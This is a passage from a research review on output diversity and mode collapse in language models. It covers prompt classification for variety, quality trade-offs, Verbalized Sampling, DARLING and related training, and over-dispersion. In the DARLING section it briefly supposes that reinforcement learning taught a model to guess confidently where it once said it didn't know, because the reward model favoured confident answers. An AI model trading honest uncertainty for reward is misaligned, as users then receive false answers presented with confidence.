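They think the main explanation is the availability of data. Machine learning usually needs many examples, so scientists who want to use it choose topics that have them, such as proteins with known structures. AI adoption was closely related to the availability of data on a topic and almost unrelated to the topic's funding priority or earlier impact. If they are right, even a language model with a very wide output distribution wouldn't help much with questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce.

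Other large studies only partly agree. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, analyzed 227 million scholarly works and also found that research using AI was concentrated in fewer topics. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel on average, though its novelty depended on how scientists used AI. Both findings can be true, because each paper can combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group cover fewer topics.

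### Research ideas from language models

Experiments test the role of language models' output more directly. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five language models and five prompting systems. They started each idea from five published papers and instructed the models to be novel. The average distance in meaning between ideas in the same research area was 0.554, which is 7.5% lower than the 0.599 between human-written papers.

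Using several models added little variety, since the average distance between ideas from different models was only 0.570. GPT-5.4 produced the least varied ideas of the five models, with 11% less variety than the matching human papers. The agents mostly proposed new ways to study existing questions. Of all the ideas, 90.4% included a new method, but only 10.5% included a research question that was absent from the starting papers.

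The 7.5% may overstate the difference in topics because format can also affect embeddings. The ideas came from a few systems with fixed formats, whereas thousands of people wrote the papers. The experiment also shows what agents propose when they work alone, and scientists can reject those proposals.

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied how scientists use such suggestions, based on more than half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the model what to investigate. Those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. A narrow model could therefore influence the choice of topic most when a scientist doesn't have one yet.

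Grant applications offer evidence from that early stage of research. *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Qian and colleagues of US grant proposals and awards from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had modified and measured how much the abstract differed in meaning from projects the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with more signs of AI were more similar to those projects. This could mean that the models steered scientists toward familiar topics, that scientists with conventional topics used AI more, or that AI editing made the abstracts sound more alike.

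At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with more signs of AI use were more likely to win funding. The winning projects produced slightly more papers in their first year or two, but the increase was in routine studies, not highly cited ones. If AI does make proposals more conventional, it may help applicants while leaving the agency with fewer unusual projects to choose from.

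## Asking for variety only where the task calls for it

A scientist might ask a model for ten different research questions, then for a unit conversion. A method that increases variety for every prompt helps with the first request but makes the response to the second worse. Jain and colleagues therefore sort prompts by the kind of difference between answers that a user would care about, then ask the model for only that kind.

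| Category | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Which project won the 2014 ACM Software System Award? | Only the wording, if anything |
| Many correct answers | Name a Harry Potter book. | The answer |
| Random choice | Pick a number between 1 and 100. | The option |
| Problem with one correct result | If 2<sup>8</sup> = 4<sup>x</sup>, what is x? | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | Tighten a loose door knob without a screwdriver. | The solution or the method |
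| Encyclopedia question | Did any major countries bring back the death penalty after prohibiting it? | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Write a love poem with four lines. | Plot, genre, tone, point of view |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a birthday gift for a friend. | The view or suggestion |

### Sorting the prompt first

The method first gives the model short definitions of the categories, and the model replies with the letter of the one that fits the prompt. A program then adds an instruction written for that category. For a mathematics problem, the instruction requests several solutions that use different strategies and states that there is only one correct answer. Earlier methods asked only for "different" responses, without specifying what kind of difference was useful.

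One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Should cities prioritize cars or public transit?" With ordinary sampling, GPT-4o gave the same sentence three times, "Cities should prioritize public transit to promote sustainability." Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also repeatedly favored transit. The paper's method has the model classify the prompt as advice or opinion, and adds an instruction to give five responses with different viewpoints. Some of GPT-4o's responses still favored transit, but another was "Cars should take precedence for cities with scattered populations." Claude added a balanced position. Gemini's new responses mentioned the environment and congestion, which may only be further reasons for the same side.

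Jain and colleagues picked this example by hand, and other examples turned out differently. When they asked the models for a hard question to pose to humanity, the method made GPT-4o's responses much more varied but Claude's and Gemini's less varied, because those two had already given a wide range of questions.

The method produces a set of responses, so someone still has to decide what the user sees. In one of the test prompts, a user wants a single name for his son because a list of options makes him anxious. A program could pick one of the five generated names at random, which would give different parents different names. Using a reward model to pick the best of the five might give nearly everyone the same name again.

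The first step, classifying the prompt, can also fail. The three commercial models chose the same category as the researchers for 82% to 86% of prompts, but Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 56% and Mistral-7B for 46%. A small model that misclassifies a history question as creative writing would get an instruction to vary the story.

### What people count as different

To check the categories against human judgment, Jain and colleagues showed 22 annotators 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses. Half decided whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different. The other half did the same but also saw the definition for the prompt's category. The majority votes of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the definitions mostly match what people notice without help. The study left out mathematics problems because several annotators couldn't follow the solutions.

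The researchers then compared automatic measures with the votes of the group that saw no definitions. Language model judges that saw the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those votes, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for a count of differing words.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to embeddings. The human votes and the judges' verdicts are both yes or no, whereas a distance can take any value. If half of the pairs are different and no distances are tied, even a measure that ranks every different pair above every similar one gets a correlation of only about 0.87. The paper's appendix tests embeddings more fairly, using the share of annotators who called a pair different. The judges still score higher, at 0.81 to 0.85 against 0.68 for embeddings.

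But the judges' lead over embeddings comes mostly from prompts with short, checkable answers. For creative writing, the three judges scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, while embeddings scored 0.79. Each category had only 15 pairs, and people agreed with each other least about creative writing, so nobody has yet shown that the judges are better where variety matters most.

### What the extra variety costs

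Researchers often report that more diverse responses are worse. Jain and colleagues argue that much of this trade-off comes from measuring diversity and quality badly. Word counts treat rephrasing as diversity, and the reward models that many studies use to measure quality can score one of two equally good answers higher for no clear reason. When asked for a number,「I picked the number 42" and "I picked the number 6" are equally good replies, but the reward model in this study scored the first 0.35 and the second −0.25.

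They replaced the reward model with a checklist. A language model writes three to five yes-or-no questions for each prompt, such as whether a riddle has an answer, and then rates each response from 1 to 5. The table shows their results for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave five responses per prompt.

| Category | Different responses, ordinary sampling | Different responses, with the method | Quality, ordinary sampling | Quality, with the method |
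|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Many correct answers | 1.2 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Random choice | 2.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Problem with one correct result | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Problem with many solutions | 1.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Encyclopedia question | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Creative writing | 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

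Variety increased greatly, although the judges that counted different responses used nearly the same definitions as the model's instructions. The drop in quality was not negligible, contrary to the paper's description. Quality scores fell very little for creative writing, but by 0.6 to 0.7 points in three other categories. GPT-4o's scores fell by a full point on both encyclopedia questions and problems with many solutions, and the latter drop was about ten times its standard error.

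Part of this loss may come from the test, which made the model fit all five responses into 1,024 tokens, the limit for a single response under ordinary sampling. When GPT-4o wrote its responses one after another, each with the full limit, it lost only about 0.4 points in these two categories. But some of the loss is probably real, because good solutions can run out. In the door knob puzzle, the screws have unusual heads and the best available tool is a pair of rusty pliers. One response that counts as different is to wrap a rubber band around the knob, with a note that this won't tighten the screws.

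The checklist can also miss a loss of quality. For the love poem, it covers only whether the response is a poem, is about love and has four lines, so a dull poem gets full marks. Better measurement does shrink the trade-off, but the near-zero loss of quality measured for creative writing depends on a test that most competent writing would pass.

### Temperature and lists

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to add variety, but also the least selective. When Jain and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 2, the number of different responses out of five rose from 1.2 to 1.9 for creative writing and from 1.6 to 2.4 for questions with one correct answer. Quality ratings hardly changed, partly because the sampling program discarded the least likely tokens. This also limited how much variety the higher temperature could add.

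Verbalized Sampling, the method of Zhang and colleagues, aims for variety by changing the request. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each. A program then draws one joke according to those probabilities. A model with mode collapse still tends to give its most typical response, but that response is now a list, which has room for less typical jokes.

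The raters' taste for familiar text, which Zhang and colleagues blame for much of the collapse, persists even when an alternative is equally correct, so a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly also learns this habit. The formula from the section on mathematics shows what follows. Suppose familiarity adds $\alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to a response's reward, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability before training. The trained distribution is then

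$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{r(y)/\beta} .$$

If three equally good jokes start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, then α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 give an exponent of 3, and the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%. Lowering β to 0.01 raises the first joke's share to 99.6%. Without the bonus for familiarity, the shares wouldn't change.

Asking a model for a list of answers seems to increase variety more than asking for their probabilities does. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model gives. A single answer from GPT-4o covered 6%. When the model could list up to ten answers, a plain request for all the answers covered 48%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which also asks for probabilities, covered 44%. With up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% and the Verbalized Sampling prompt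 covered 78%.

Stated probabilities are more useful to someone who wants answers in the right proportions, such as a researcher simulating a survey. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models matched human responses more closely when they stated probabilities than when they were sampled repeatedly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts meant to correct the samples. One informed the model that 94.5% of its digits had been 3s. Another told it to draw a number between 0 and 1 and use that to choose, but the model still has to pick that number at random, which it does badly. It is safer to have ordinary code sample from the probabilities the model states.

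Variety is harder to sustain over a long search. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that methods designed to give a small set of varied answers start producing repeats long before users have learned enough to make a final choice. It proposes a different sampling method for such searches.

### Training that rewards variety

Developers can also change the training reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduced a method called DARLING. It multiplies a response's quality reward by how much the response differs, on average, from the other responses to the same prompt, so a good joke that matches all the others earns no reward.

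Jain and colleagues tried DARLING on Llama-3.1-8B, along with their own version, which used their eight categories to define what counts as different. For questions with one correct answer, their version rewarded agreement instead of variety. The table shows the number of different responses out of five at temperature 1.

| Training | One correct answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
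| No further training | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| DARLING | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| DARLING with the eight categories | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

DARLING doubled the variety in creative writing compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and adding the categories increased it further. But all three kinds of training made the model give about four different answers to questions with only one correct answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased variety in factual answers and reduced it in stories, which is the opposite of what users want. Before training, the model may often have answered "I don't know", which counts as the same response each time, and then learned to guess because the reward model scored confident answers higher. Rewarding agreement hardly helped, perhaps because more than half of the training prompts asked for creative writing.

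*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) avoids this problem by making variety optional. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, and the system prompt assigns it a different role each time, identified only by a number ("You are role 3"). Each response above a quality threshold is rewarded for its distance from the nearest of the other five, so two identical responses earn no diversity reward, however unusual the rest are. When the role is left out, the model goes back to giving one standard answer, which is what someone asking for Einstein's birthday needs.

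In 100 responses to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On four sets of open-ended prompts, an embedding-based measure of diversity rose by 156%. Average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10 percentage points, though ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some of that gain. A varied set requires generating six responses instead of one. The quality threshold is fairly low, since it is the score of the worst of five responses by the original model plus a fraction of the gap between their average and best scores. The evidence comes from one small model with its written reasoning turned off.

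Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, go back further, to the base model's training. Their method separates what a response is about from how it is written:

1. Before training the base model, label each document with its topic, domain, main action and so on, and put the labels in front of the text.
2. In post-training, teach the model to write good responses for given labels, but don't train it on the choice of labels.
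3. When a user sends a prompt, let the model first write labels and then a response that fits them.

This method keeps the variety of subjects in the original training text while improving the writing. On short stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters lost about 85% less variety than one with standard imitation training. But a developer must label the base model's training text and train on it from the start, so the method can't restore variety to a finished model.

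### Whether prompting is enough

Jiang and colleagues, who reported the "Artificial Hivemind", originally concluded that developers need to change training. They had tried min-p, a sampling rule that discards tokens much less likely than the top one, but the responses were still similar to one another. Karouzos and colleagues also focus on training, because Olmo 3 lost its variety during training and turning off its reasoning didn't restore it. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* tested book reviews and code, and found that simple changes to sampling or prompts weren't enough.

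Schaeffer and colleagues object that one failed sampling rule is no evidence against prompting. They add that min-p's own human evaluations don't show that it increases diversity, and that Jiang and colleagues never demonstrated a training change that works. They then tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This prompt raised a measure of how many independent ways the responses vary from 13.8 to 44.8. These responses were also the shortest, so longer text can't explain the gain.

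The change in ideas was much smaller. Among the responses that a language model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labeling model also failed to classify about twice as many responses as before, so the new metaphors may have been more original or more obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test the quality of the new metaphors. Variety also increased less between models than within them. If every model avoids the river metaphor, they may all choose the same second one.

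Springer and colleagues provide the best evidence that prompting for variety has limits. They asked models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for stories and measured the variety of characters, places, genres and other elements. Asking for several stories at once made post-trained models more varied, but still less varied than their base models. The gap grew with model size, because variety increased with size in base models and usually decreased in post-trained ones.

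These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Prompting can get five distinct gifts or viewpoints out of current models, and it is easy to try. A company can add the instruction for its users, so they don't need to know about the problem. But prompting probably can't restore everything a base model could have written. That loss matters more to someone who needs hundreds of ideas, or to a company whose model writes stories for millions of people. Only developers can restore that variety, and so far they have tested methods for doing so on small models.

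### Too much variety

A model can also be more varied than the people it is meant to represent, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion. They divide the similarity among a model's answers by the similarity among people's answers, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion. Suppose 90% of people choose one answer to a survey question and 10% choose another. Two randomly chosen people give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If a model splits its answers evenly, two of its answers match 50% of the time, for a ratio of 0.61, and the 10% minority looks like half of the population. A model that always gives the majority answer has a ratio of 1.22.

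On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves too much. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to 1. It also helped models that were too varied on programming problems, which makes it the only remedy here that corrects both too little and too much variety. However, it requires answers from the right population.

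If answers to a factual question differ in more than wording, some of them are wrong. When asked about the 2014 ACM award, GPT-4o gave answers that included Apache Hadoop and the Eclipse Project, but the correct answer is Mach, an operating system kernel. When Jain and colleagues followed such questions with "Can you generate a different response?", GPT-4o gave an average of 2.2 different answers in five attempts. A user who asks for another version of a correct answer may therefore get a false one.

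Encyclopedia questions are riskier because some variety is legitimate. Historians can give different reasons for a war, but a model that has to produce five perspectives may invent one or stretch the facts. When asked about countries that restored the death penalty after prohibiting it, GPT-4o named Pakistan, which had only suspended executions. Under the instruction for this category, the model must rely on credible references but doesn't have to name them, so the user can't easily check its claims.

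The instruction for questions with one correct answer has the opposite fault. It tells the model that its answer should stay the same, and GPT-4o gave the same answer all five times. On the obscure factual questions that made up most of this category, that answer was right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary sampling, though with 50 questions the difference could be chance. Ordinary sampling also produced about two different answers per question, a useful warning that the instruction removed. For these questions, a program should sample the model several times without asking for variety or agreement, and tell the user when the answers differ.
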